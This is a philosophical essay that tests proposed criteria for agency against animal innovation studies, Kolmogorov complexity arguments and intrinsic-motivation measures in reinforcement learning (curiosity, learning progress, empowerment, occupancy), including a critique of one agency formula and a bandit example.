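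Perry, Barrett and Godoy (2017) made the most careful attempt to solve this problem in *Older, sociable capuchins (Cebus capucinus) invent more social behaviors*. They studied 234 wild capuchins in ten groups for ten years, and counted a behaviour in the second five years as new only if it had been absent from the first five. They found 187 such behaviours. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* reports more than 35,000 hours of observation in each five-year period.

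Even a baseline like that can mislead. Suppose the monkeys in one group do something unusual at random times, once every five years on average. There is a 37% chance that they don't do it during a five-year baseline, and if they do it afterwards, it will look like an invention. With a one-year baseline the chance is 82%, and with a fifteen-year baseline it is 5%. These figures assume that observers see everything, which they don't. *Innovation in wild Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)* gives the same warning about rare behaviours.

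A change of surroundings can also bring out behaviour that an animal was already capable of. *Bridging Captive and Wild Studies* notes that captive animals can show tendencies that do not appear in the wild, for instance because they are under less time pressure. The ball-rolling bumblebees may be an example. The balls were new to them, but it is much less clear that each bee invented a new behaviour.

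Whether behaviour counts as new also depends on how finely observers describe it. Perry and colleagues point out that animals build all their behaviour, new or old, from movements typical of the species. An observer who records only those movements will find almost nothing new, while one who records every detail will find almost everything new, even a kitten chasing a leaf, because it has never chased that particular leaf round that particular chair. A fixed coding scheme keeps the level of detail consistent, but researchers still have to choose that level.

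These problems matter because Tahar suggests measuring an individual's or a group's agency by how often it invents. Lefebvre reports that chimpanzees account for 60% of recorded innovations in primates, but species that attract more research also yield more reports. When he corrects for research effort, most of the leading genera remain in the leading group, but the macaques, Imo's genus, drop out. The correction helps with comparisons between species, but an observer can't use it to judge whether what one whale did with one fish was new.

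### Accidents, injuries and routine

A bird that has eaten fermented berries may stagger in a way that nobody has recorded in its flock. A dog with a damaged inner ear may start walking in circles. Both behaviours are new, and the animal's own muscles produce them, unlike the fall of the trapped deer. If they count as inventions, an animal can qualify as an agent because it is drunk or injured.

Tahar could exclude them with the condition on form. Alcohol acting on an ordinary bird's body explains the staggering, so genes and environment account for it. But if "environment" covers everything that has happened to an animal, genes and environment seem to account for Imo's washing too, given sandy potatoes, water nearby and eighteen months of experience as a macaque. If it covers less, so that Imo's history counts as part of her rather than her environment, then the dog's damaged ear counts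 as part of the dog in the same way. Tahar doesn't give the principled reason the condition needs for treating the two histories differently.

Perry and colleagues deliberately count useless behaviours, disadvantageous ones and probable accidents as inventions. This definition suits their study of where new traditions come from, because a tradition can start with an accident, but it is too broad for a test of agency.

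Requiring an effect on evolution would exclude most accidents and injuries. A bird's drunken stagger, for example, is not taken up by other birds and alters no selective pressures. But Tahar requires such an effect only of evolutionary agents, and if she required it for agency in general, she would lose many apparent cases of agency too. Other group members later showed only 22% of the capuchins' new behaviours, and even the inventors kept only about a fifth in their own repertoires. The salmon-carrying whales would probably fail as well, since their habit died out and has no known effect on selection.

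Some accidents also pass the test under this reply. If a monkey drops a potato in a stream by chance, likes the result and has observant companions, the accident can spread just as a deliberate invention would, and it is strange for one monkey's agency to depend on whether others copy it. Tahar also holds that an invention which comes to affect selection does so because it helps the animal survive and reproduce. The extra condition would therefore pick out useful behaviour, the opposite of what is wanted by someone looking for behaviour without gain.

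The definition also excludes too much. A cat stalking a bird in the usual way is doing nothing new, and neither is a surgeon removing her thousandth appendix. Imo invented something when she first washed a potato, but washing soon became routine for her. The monkeys that learned it from her invented nothing, since the behaviour already existed in their group.

Tahar can answer that she is defining agents, not actions. One invention shows that Imo is an agent, and she doesn't stop being one when she washes the next potato. This answer covers the surgeon, who has surely done something original at some point, but not the macaques that only ever copied. Tahar leaves open whether one animal's invention entitles us to call the rest of its species agents. If it does, Imo's companions qualify, but only because of something another macaque did. And if routine hunting is something an agent does and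 a drunken stagger is not, something other than novelty must distinguish them.

### Behaviour that nobody can compress

Tahar describes inventiveness as a capacity for behaviour that was "truly unpredictable" given the repertoire and the conditions. A bolder proposal relies on unpredictability alone, so researchers would not have to spend years observing the repertoire. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that a genuinely autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside, and that this provides a principled way to distinguish autonomous systems from others.

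Azadi calls a system autonomous if its internal states do not depend only on its present input, its own logic contributes to its actions, and it both senses and changes its environment. He then argues that any such system that can pursue arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation a computer can. For systems that powerful, some questions about future behaviour are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure answers them correctly in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

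Azadi infers computing power from autonomy without enough justification. A thermostat has an internal state, because between its two switching temperatures its behaviour depends on what it did before. It also senses the room and warms it, so on a plain reading of his definition of autonomy it is autonomous, yet it can't run arbitrary programs. His proof gives the agent a rule that imitates a universal computer, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a system can follow such a rule.

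He also makes a claim about information that one can check directly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a record is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A record of a million alternating thermostat clicks has low complexity, because a short program can print "on, off" half a million times. A record with no pattern has high complexity, because the program has to contain more or less the whole record.

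Azadi claims that when no shortcut can predict a system, the complexity of its history grows linearly with time, so each step adds a roughly constant amount of new information. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, restates this as a requirement for an agent's history.

A coin meets it too. Flip a fair coin 100 times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, all equally likely. Programs are also strings of 0s and 1s, and the number of programs shorter than 50 bits is

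1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁴⁹ = 2⁵⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ records have a complexity below 50. The chance of getting one of them is less than 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion.

The same count works for longer records, and the chance halves with every two extra flips. The chances for all lengths from 100 flips onwards add up to less than four in a million billion. So if someone flips the coin forever, the record's complexity will almost certainly never drop below half the record's length after the first hundred flips. The complexity therefore grows linearly, even though the coin is not an agent.

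This shows that linear growth in complexity can't distinguish agents from noise. It doesn't refute the claim that every agent's history must grow in complexity, since a requirement can be correct even if non-agents also meet it. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) accept a related argument about free will, that randomness alone does not make a decision free.

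The requirement can also exclude agents. If a kitten and its surroundings were deterministic, their joint history would fail the requirement, even though a coin passes it. Azadi applies his claim to deterministic systems, whose starting state fixes everything that follows. Given that state, a program needs only the system's rule and the number of steps to reproduce the whole history. The rule has a fixed length, and writing the number one million takes only 20 bits. The complexity of the history therefore grows at most with the logarithm of time, however long the program takes to run. Azadi treats a history that is slow to compute as though it were long to describe.

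A thermostat in changeable weather can also pass the test, because its switching follows the outside temperature and will be partly random if the weather is. One could prevent this by giving the program the weather record and counting only what the thermostat adds, which would be almost nothing. This version would still count a coin as an agent and exclude a kitten whose behaviour was deterministic.

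Kapelko also notices the problem that an ideal optimiser is predictable, because it always does the best thing. He replies that predicting a real agent would require knowing its entire past experience as well as its formula. That may be true, but it makes unpredictability depend on what the observer knows, and a person is still an agent even if a friend can predict what they will order for lunch.

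Researchers also could not confirm by observation that a record is incompressible. A compression program can prove that a shorter description exists by finding a pattern, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The digits of π, for example, look patternless, but a short program can print them. No general method computes Kolmogorov complexity, so a researcher who found no pattern could not rule one out, just as a researcher who had never seen a whale carry a salmon before could not conclude that the behaviour was new.

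Azadi could give up linear growth and rely on *computational irreducibility* instead. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its outcome much faster than by running it. But his own example of irreducibility comes from Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Hardly anyone would call that an agent. Azadi also denies that any artificial intelligence, however complex, can have genuine agency, even though computers can run Rule 110. He must therefore be using something other than irreducibility to distinguish agents from non-agents.

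Krumm and Müller think irreducibility explains at most why agents *appear* free. They propose looking instead at what a successful prediction must contain. In their example, a cook makes an omelette because he remembers his late wife, and a computer locked in a safe predicts his choice from a scan of his brain and apartment. They ask whether the computer could have got the right answer without representing the memory, regardless of whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If it could not, the cook's thoughts are in a sense the source of the choice, a property they call *computational sourcehood*.

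This avoids the mistake of treating randomness as a sign of agency, and it allows an agent to be predictable. But Krumm and Müller have not proved that every successful prediction must work this way. They conjecture that it holds for most programs, whatever those programs compute, and a property that common would not distinguish agents from other programs.

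## Curiosity and control as measurable drives

Several researchers have defined learning and control as quantities that can be calculated. Their work suggests another condition for behaviour that the earlier criteria leave unexplained. Behaviour without immediate gain would count towards agency if the system behaves that way because it increases what the system knows or can do. A kitten that leaves a full bowl to look behind the refrigerator might meet this condition, since it may well be learning something or finding out what it can move. A coin's record of tosses has no pattern, but the coin would not meet the condition because it learns nothing by landing.

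### The dispute over an exploratory drive

Around 1950, the leading theory of animal motivation held that animals act to reduce *drives* such as hunger, thirst and pain, and learn whatever behaviour reduces them. The American psychologist Clark Hull had done most to develop it. Harry Harlow and his colleagues then gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys took it apart repeatedly and got better at it, although they received no food for doing so.

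Some drive theorists responded by adding a drive to explore, and Harlow proposed one to manipulate objects. Robert White objected in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959) that these had little in common with hunger. Hunger comes from a lack of something in the body, and eating ends it, but a monkey fiddling with a hasp has no bodily need that opening it would meet. Animals also seek stimulation, whereas an animal that acted only to reduce its drives should prefer less of it. White argued that animals and children act for the sake of *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with their surroundings, and that a playing child enjoys a feeling of efficacy when it makes something happen.

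White's objections count against calling curiosity a drive like hunger, but they don't protect the gainless criterion. The feeling of efficacy raises the same problem as enjoyment. If it counts as an immediate gain, then gain explains the monkey's play after all. A defender of the criterion might point to some other behaviour that efficacy doesn't explain, but a critic can always add another reward to cover it. Any system, whether a kitten, a thermostat or a falling stone, perfectly maximises a reward that assigns 1 to every action that fits the way it behaves and 0 to every other action.

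The defender can reply that the list of gains must be fixed before anyone watches the animal, and that it may include only external gains. Fixing the list in advance stops the critic from inventing a reward for each new observation. Limiting it to external gains gives a reason to leave curiosity off, but "external" needs a definition, because a kitten's pleasure in pouncing arises inside it and so, in a sense, does its pleasure in eating.

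*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward as *extrinsic* if it depends only on the state and the action, so it stays the same while the system learns. A reward is *intrinsic* if it depends on the system's own policy or on the probabilities of what happens next, so it can change as the system improves its policy or learns how its surroundings work. Sugar is extrinsic because it is worth as much to an equally hungry bee on the hundredth visit as on the first. Surprise at how a ball rolls is intrinsic because it wears off.

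On this definition, a fixed, inborn pleasure in pouncing is extrinsic even though it occurs in the kitten's head. A kitten that pounces only for that pleasure is collecting a gain, as it does when it eats, while one that chases a leaf only as long as it can still learn from it is not. An observer could try to tell the two apart by checking whether the kitten loses interest as the leaf becomes familiar, but a kitten can also lose interest because it is tired. Age can also affect interest, as it did for the ball-rolling bumblebees.

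The reply therefore stops the regress, but it only sorts rewards by whether they change with learning. It still needs an argument that pursuing rewards that change is a sign of agency. That argument depends on what exactly the system pursues, and there are at least four proposals.

### Prediction error

In the first proposal, a system seeks out whatever it predicts badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built this into programs that play video games. Machine-learning researchers call such a program an agent whatever it does, so "program" is the safer word here. At each step it does the following:

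1. It turns the current view of the game, sₜ, and the next view, sₜ₊₁, into short lists of numbers called *features*, written φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁). It learns which features to use by practising a guessing task, in which it has to work out from two successive views which action came between them.
2. It predicts the next features from the current ones and the action it takes. The prediction is φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
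3. It compares the prediction with what actually appears, and receives a reward for the error:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the differences in each feature are squared and added together, and the constant η sets the scale. For example, with an η of 1, a prediction of (1, 1) and actual features of (3, 1), the reward is half of 2² + 0², which is 2.

The guessing task is meant to filter out irrelevant change. Leaves moving in a breeze are hard to predict pixel by pixel, but they don't help in guessing which button the program pressed, so the features don't need to include them.

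The program's policy favours actions that lead to large prediction errors, while its predictor learns to reduce those errors. A place that was rewarding on the first visit therefore comes to give little reward, and the policy shifts to other places.

In one test, Pathak and colleagues placed the program in a maze from the game *Doom*, 270 steps from a goal that gave the only outside reward. The program always learned to reach the goal with curiosity but never without it. From 350 steps away, the curious program achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no outside reward, it got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because a program that dies early encounters only a small and soon familiar part of the game. The curious program got no further because it could not cross a pit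 that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the same drive in 54 environments without outside rewards. In about three quarters of the 48 Atari games among them, a program trained only on curiosity scored more points than one that pressed buttons at random. They also used the drive to control both paddles in the tennis game *Pong*, and the rallies grew longer until they broke the software running the game.

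In *Pong*, a rally that neither side is trying to win looks a lot like play. It doesn't serve the usual function of a stroke, and nothing in the score prompts the program to start it. Yet the program's designers know exactly what reward it receives and when. If the program is not an agent, then pursuing prediction error is not enough for agency, even when the resulting behaviour looks like play.

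### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that the reward should come from improvement in prediction, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues later developed the idea for robots. Its simplest form compares the average error over an earlier stretch of time with the average over a recent one:

r = ē(earlier) − ē(recent)

Suppose a kitten's errors in predicting a leaf's movements are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 on five successive chases. Its progress, the drop in error from one chase to the next, is 3, 2, 1 and then 0. A bare wall gives an error of 0 every time, and an unpredictable flickering light might give an error of 6 every time, so neither allows any progress. A system that pursues error would end up watching the light, whereas one that pursues progress would chase the leaf until its predictions stopped improving and then look for something else.

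Learning progress fits what people usually mean by curiosity better than prediction error does, since most of us lose interest both in what we already know and in what we can't learn. It also fits Harlow's monkeys, which kept working at the puzzle while they improved. It fits the bumblebees less well, because they didn't get faster at rolling balls. That is only weak evidence against learning progress, since a bee might learn to predict how a ball moves without rolling it any faster.

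Learning progress is difficult to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do so in the settings they studied, and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) says that methods for measuring it need a lot of computation and are hard to scale. A program at least keeps a record of its errors, whereas someone watching a kitten has to infer from its behaviour what it expected.

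A learner that forgets can also satisfy the drive by relearning the same lesson repeatedly, as long as the measure of progress leaves out the errors that return in between.

### Empowerment

A system can also seek control, which is closer to what White called competence. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured control by how much of what a system does could show up in what it later senses. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they restated this as the options that an organism has and can perceive.

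Actions add to an agent's empowerment only if they have different effects and the agent can perceive the difference. Turning a page with the left hand or the right hand leaves the same page open, so someone who could see only the page would have one option, while a reader who also feels which hand moved has two. A neurosurgeon might know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you can never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

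The formula comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It treats the system's actions as a message and its later sensations as the message received. Write Aⁿ for a sequence of n actions and S for what the system senses after them. The information that the sensation carries about the actions is

I(Aⁿ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Aⁿ)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the sensation, in bits, before one knows what the system did. H(S | Aⁿ) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows. The result depends on how often the system uses each action, so Klyubin and colleagues take the highest value that any mixture of actions can give:

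empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; S)

For example, a program on a square grid might be able to move up, down, left or right and sense which cell it is in. When nothing blocks it, its four moves lead to four different cells. If it makes each move equally often, H(S) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The result of each move is certain, so H(S | A) is 0, and the program's one-step empowerment is 2 bits.

In a corner, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was. The moves then have only three different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To reach that value, it must produce each result a third of the time, for example by using each blocked move a sixth of the time. If it used all four moves equally, it would stay put half the time, and the information would be only 1.5 bits. Beside a single wall, it still has the full 2 bits, because the blocked move lets it stay put,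 which counts as a fourth result.

Suppose the program is in a room that moves it to a random neighbouring cell whatever it does. H(S) is still 2 bits, but so is H(S | A), because the result doesn't depend on the move. Its empowerment is therefore 0. It would also be 0 if every move led to the same cell, a case that *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) mentions. If each move works as intended with probability ½ and otherwise sends the program in a random direction, its empowerment is about 0.45 bits, much closer to 0 than to the 2 bits it would have if every move worked.

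Two moves in the open make 16 possible sequences, but they lead to only nine cells, since some sequences end in the same place, such as up-then-left and left-then-up. Two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, instead of the 4 bits that 16 different cells would give.

These values depend on what counts as a sensation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the designer select which parts of the future state matter, because an agent need not care about all of them. It also adds noise to the sensor, since a perfect sensor of a continuous world could carry unlimited information.

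Empowerment describes what a system *could* do. A later introduction to the measure, also called *Empowerment* (2013), stresses that an empowerment-driven agent doesn't follow the mixture of actions that gives the maximum. The program on the grid doesn't have to move at random to have 2 bits. If empowerment drives it, it calculates the value of each place it can reach and goes where the value is highest, so it leaves the corner. This requires a separate value for each state of the surroundings, as *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* explains, because a single overall figure would give no reason to prefer one place to another.

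Klyubin and colleagues suggest that many ordinary goods are really means of control. A bacterium in a sugary place lives longer and so can reach more places, and a person with money has more options. This is a problem for the gainless criterion, because the pursuit of food can then be described as the pursuit of control, just as play could be described as the pursuit of a gain under the regress. If both descriptions fit the same behaviour, one can't use them to divide behaviour into two kinds.

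### Occupying future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep doing varied things for as long as possible. They reward a system for taking actions that its policy makes improbable and for reaching states that were improbable given those actions. If π(a | s) is the probability of an action in a state and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the state that follows, the total reward is

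R = −Σ γᵗ ln[ π(aₜ | sₜ)^α · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β ]

where γ is the discount factor. On average this equals

Σ γᵗ [ α H(actions) + β H(next states) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the system's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that a system could maximise this by moving at random in an open space with no hazards, so a purely random mover passes there. Where the system can starve or be killed, random movement may no longer be best, because a dead system has no further options. Suppose a program has four moves, γ is 0.9, and only variety of action counts. Moving at random gives it 2 bits per step, for a discounted total of 20 bits if it lives forever but only 13 if it starves after ten steps. If it could instead walk straight to food, taking three steps with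 no variety, and never go hungry again, it would get 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6 bits. It is therefore better off going to the food first and moving at random afterwards.

In a simulated building of four rooms with a little food in each, a program that maximised food stayed near one source most of the time. A random walker starved before it had explored much of the building. The occupancy program went into all four rooms, but when its energy was low, it headed for food with hardly any variation.

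A second simulation had a mouse, a cat, one food source and an obstacle. The mouse often teased the cat, led it round the obstacle and then took the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. In a third simulation, the program had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. It swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing.

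Some researchers hold that food is only a means and that occupying future paths is the end, which reverses the usual view of exploration as a means of finding food. In simulations, programs built on the two views behave differently, so the views are more than two descriptions of the same thing. But the programs used for comparison were rewarded only for food or survival. A critic could add curiosity to the rewards and could then produce a program that wanders too. The dispute over real animals would then return to the question of which gains to count as rewards.

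*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, joins exploration and preference in one formula. According to Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, an agent is more likely to choose a course of action the lower its *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between what the agent predicts will happen and what it prefers to happen. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. A person who has dropped their keys at night and looks first under the street lamp is reducing ambiguity, because there they would at least see whether the keys were there. Da Costa and colleagues show that the same quantity can't fall below

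−(expected preference for what one observes) − (expected information gained about the world)

so a low value tends to go with getting what one prefers and finding things out.

The main attraction of this theory is that exploration needs no separate bonus. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that the theory leaves little room for varied behaviour. In the version they analyse, the best policy is deterministic, and in a deterministic world the agent behaves exactly like one that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

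Active inference is too broad a theory to separate agents from simple optimisers. Da Costa and colleagues say that any reinforcement-learning algorithm that fits their assumptions can in principle be rewritten as active inference. Their example is PID control, a standard rule for regulating machines. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that modern thermostats use PID control.

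### The noisy television

A television showing static produces a new, unpredictable picture at every moment, so a program that seeks prediction error should keep watching it indefinitely. Even with a perfect model of the static, the program's average error would equal the entropy of the picture, because knowing that the static is random doesn't help to predict the next picture.

Pathak and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing 40% of the program's view with white noise. The program still reached the goal every time, because its features left out the noise, which had nothing to do with its actions. A program that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

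Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end. A program trained only on that reward never found it, while one that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some programs eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

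Filtering by relevance fails here because a change of channel shows that the program pressed the button, so including the picture in the features now helps with the guessing task. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also concludes that features of this kind are vulnerable to noise that the program can trigger.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model that can't represent the answer or lacks information it needs, and a failure of the learning process. Only the first is a good reason to explore. They therefore have the program predict the output of a second network, which has fixed random settings and receives the current picture. The same picture always gives the same output, so a television that flips between a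 few channels soon becomes predictable and stops attracting the program. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still trap such a program forever.

A program rewarded for learning progress avoids the static without such a device. Once it has learned how often each picture appears, its errors stop falling and the reward stops. But an endless supply of things it can learn would still trap it. If it memorised one entry after another from an infinite telephone directory, it would make steady progress and never turn to anything else.

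Empowerment also doesn't reward the program for watching static that its actions can't affect, because empowerment is then 0. If a button switches to a random channel, the program can choose between changing the picture and leaving it alone, so its empowerment is almost 1 bit. The number of channels hardly affects this figure, because the program can't choose among them. It does affect surprise, which is about 10 bits per press with 1,000 equally likely channels.

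A working remote control is a more serious distraction for a program that maximises empowerment. If the program can select any of 1,000 channels, it has about 10 bits of one-step empowerment, five times as much as in the open grid, so it has a strong reason to stay with the television. Klyubin and colleagues similarly accept that, if evolution favoured empowerment, a creature in total darkness that could produce a flash would keep both its eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful to it.

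Under maximum occupancy, how strongly noise attracts the program depends on the weights. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the program's actions there had no effect on where it went. The program spent more time in that room when β was larger. A larger γ reduced the attraction, because a program that looks further ahead takes account of the risk of not reaching food.

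| Drive | Static that ignores the program | A button that picks a random channel |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on raw pixels | Trapped | Trapped |
| Prediction error on Pathak and colleagues' features | Not trapped | Trapped for long periods |
| Learning progress | Not trapped once errors stop falling | Not trapped once errors stop falling |
| Empowerment | Not trapped (0 bits) | Slight attraction (under 1 bit) |
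| Maximum occupancy | Depends on β and γ | Depends on β and γ |

The noisy television matters for agency because it shows that a drive can be present without the trait it is meant to indicate. Someone who counts curiosity as a sign of agency presumably means an interest in finding things out. Prediction error usually accompanies that interest, but a program that keeps watching static has high prediction error and learns nothing. Learning progress is therefore the better candidate, although it is the hardest of the four to measure.

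### Having control and seeking it

A high score on one of these measures doesn't show that the system seeks a high score. A thermostat can heat the room or not, and its thermometer reads higher or lower an hour later as a result. That gives it up to 1 bit of empowerment, which falls to 0 if the boiler is disconnected. If any empowerment above 0 were enough for agency, the thermostat would be an agent only while the boiler was connected. A fully conscious person who is completely paralysed would score close to 0.

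A better test would be whether the system acts specifically to increase the quantity. The thermostat doesn't, because it has no means of preferring a room where the boiler works to one where it doesn't, or the reverse. A researcher could test an animal in the same way by offering it two places that are equally good for food, warmth and safety but differ in how much there is to learn or control.

The bumblebees' preference for movable balls over fixed ones came close to such a test. Movable balls offer more control, but they also offer more to predict, more to learn and more varied things to do, so all four drives would produce the same preference, as would a simple inborn liking for things that roll. The flies' carousel is a little more informative because it gives a fly plenty of movement that the fly didn't produce, which prediction error or learning explains more naturally than control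 does. Separating the drives properly would take objects that differ in only one respect, such as a ball that moves unpredictably when a bee touches it and one that moves just as unpredictably by itself.

Kagan and colleagues think that what drives a behaviour matters more than the behaviour itself. They argue that programs following the maximum occupancy principle could be said to have more agency than reward-maximisers, because their actions come from internal drivers rather than rigid external goals. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose the occupancy formula, just as other programmers choose to reward a program for scoring points. So "internal" can hardly mean that the program set its own goal.

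This example also seems to conflict with Kagan and colleagues' own requirement that the way an agent transforms information must change as a result of what the agent has done. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the best policy for the four-room simulation mathematically, and it gives fixed probabilities for each action in each state. On a plain reading, the program therefore fails the requirement however varied its behaviour is, while a program that keeps revising its predictions as it plays *Pong* meets it.

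### Agency as a weighted sum

Kapelko uses two of these drives to define agency itself. His 2026 preprint, which the previous section mentioned for its use of unpredictability, says that agency arises in a system that *minimises* the function

A = α L(curiosity) + β L(empowerment) + γ L(mesa)

Here α, β and γ are weights. A *mesa-optimiser* is an optimiser that training produces inside a larger system and may have its own objective. Kapelko wants to detect such optimisers in artificial intelligence, and proposes to measure how agentic any system is by its distance from an ideal version of A.

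Kapelko is inconsistent about the sign of the curiosity term. His abstract describes curiosity as "minimizing prediction error", but his main text follows Pathak and colleagues in describing it as a reward for prediction error, which sends the agent where its model performs badly. The formula measures the error, so a system that minimised it with a positive weight would avoid surprises and could keep facing a blank wall.

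The second term has the same fault. It is the empowerment formula of Klyubin and colleagues, unchanged, and Kapelko says that an agent wants as much empowerment as it can get. But a system that minimises A with a positive β would minimise its empowerment. On the grid, the open area contributes 2 to the sum, the corner 1.58, and the room where actions have no effect 0. Read literally, the definition therefore fits an inert object better than an animal, because its supposed ideal agent would settle in that room.

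Putting minus signs in front of both terms would repair this. Pathak and colleagues do so in their combined formula, where the policy's rewards have a minus sign because the total is minimised. Their predictor's error has a plus sign in the same total, because the predictor is supposed to reduce the error that the policy is supposed to increase. Kapelko may have both roles in mind, but his single curiosity term can't perform both.

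The curiosity formula contains another slip that bears on the noisy television. Kapelko writes

D(p ‖ q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p is the true probability of each outcome and q the predicted one. The left side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The right side is a different quantity, the *cross-entropy*, which equals the divergence plus the entropy of p. They agree when the outcome is certain. For a fair coin and a system that knows it is fair, the divergence is 0 and the cross-entropy is 1 bit. A system that sought divergence would therefore lose interest in the coin once it knew the odds, while one that sought cross-entropy would watch it forever.

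Kapelko also relies on A being *convex*, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Convexity makes a function easier to minimise. He writes that he has "already shown" that A is convex and smooth, but the preceding passage argues only for smoothness. Even that argument is doubtful, because empowerment involves taking a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have a sharp corner, as the larger of x and −x does at 0.

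Unless the third term compensates, A can't both be convex and reward empowerment. Suppose a box has two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp. Someone who can press the buttons and see the lamps has 1 bit of empowerment. Crossing the wires leaves this at 1 bit. Halfway between these two arrangements, each button lights either lamp with equal probability, and empowerment is 0. This middle value is below the average of the other two, as convexity requires. But with the minus sign that makes a system seek control, the values become −1, −1 and 0, and the middle one is above the average, which violates convexity.

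One of the preprint's main conclusions depends on convexity. Kapelko argues that convexity helps training find agentic functions unusually quickly, and infers that agency is likely to emerge by itself in large models. Without convexity, that part of the argument fails. Even a function that is convex in the probabilities may not be convex in a neural network's parameters, which training adjusts.

The third term has no formula. Kapelko explains a mesa-optimiser as a function close to the ideal agentic function, but the ideal function already includes the mesa-optimiser's term, so each depends on the other. He also says that a system isn't acting as an agent when its behaviour affects neither curiosity nor empowerment and serves only the mesa-optimiser. It is odd for a definition of agency to include a term for behaviour that isn't agentic.

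Kapelko admits that the definition "rests on rather weak formal grounds" and may not be the only one. *Metric of agency*, a set of unsigned working notes on the same function, describes a more serious problem. The original plan was to count every function that contains one of the three terms as agentic, but such a function could be "absolutely anything". The preprint's distance measure is an attempt to avoid that result, but its value depends on how good the ideal is.

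With the signs corrected, the first two terms would describe a system that seeks what it can't yet predict and places where it can do a lot. That describes a kitten in a new house fairly well. It would also fit a version of Pathak and colleagues' program with an added bonus for empowerment, and calling that program an agent would require an argument beyond the formula. The corrected definition also wouldn't separate the leaf from the mouse. In a table matching common goals to the two drives, Kapelko assigns acquiring resources to empowerment, so a hungry cat stalking its dinner would count as an agent for much the same reason as a well-fed one exploring a cupboard.

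## Delayed and redescribed gain: does the criterion separate agents from simple optimisers?

The programs in the previous section explored because their designers had made novelty, learning or control rewarding. But a program whose only reward is its payoff may also explore, because information can raise later payoffs. If such a program meets the criterion, the criterion doesn't separate agents from simple optimisers.

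### A program that explores for its payoff

Suppose a program pulls one of two levers, called *arms*, in each of T rounds. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal chance, and the program can find out which only by trying it. The whole program could be one short rule that pulls B in the first round, then stays with B if the reward was 1 and switches to A for good if it was 0.

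The first pull brings 0.5 on average. Each later round brings 1 if B is the good kind and 0.6 if it isn't, which averages 0.8. The expected totals are therefore

trying B first: 0.5 + 0.8(T − 1)

pulling A every time: 0.6T

Trying B is worse with one round (0.5 against 0.6), but better with two (1.3 against 1.2) and with ten (7.7 against 6.0).

In the first round, A's average reward is 0.1 higher than B's, so immediate gain can't explain why the program pulls B. The pull is also exploration, because the program gives up the extra 0.1 in exchange for information. Any version of the criterion that requires only that the behaviour immediate gain can't explain include exploration must count this program as an agent. That is a false positive, because the program is a fixed rule with almost no memory.

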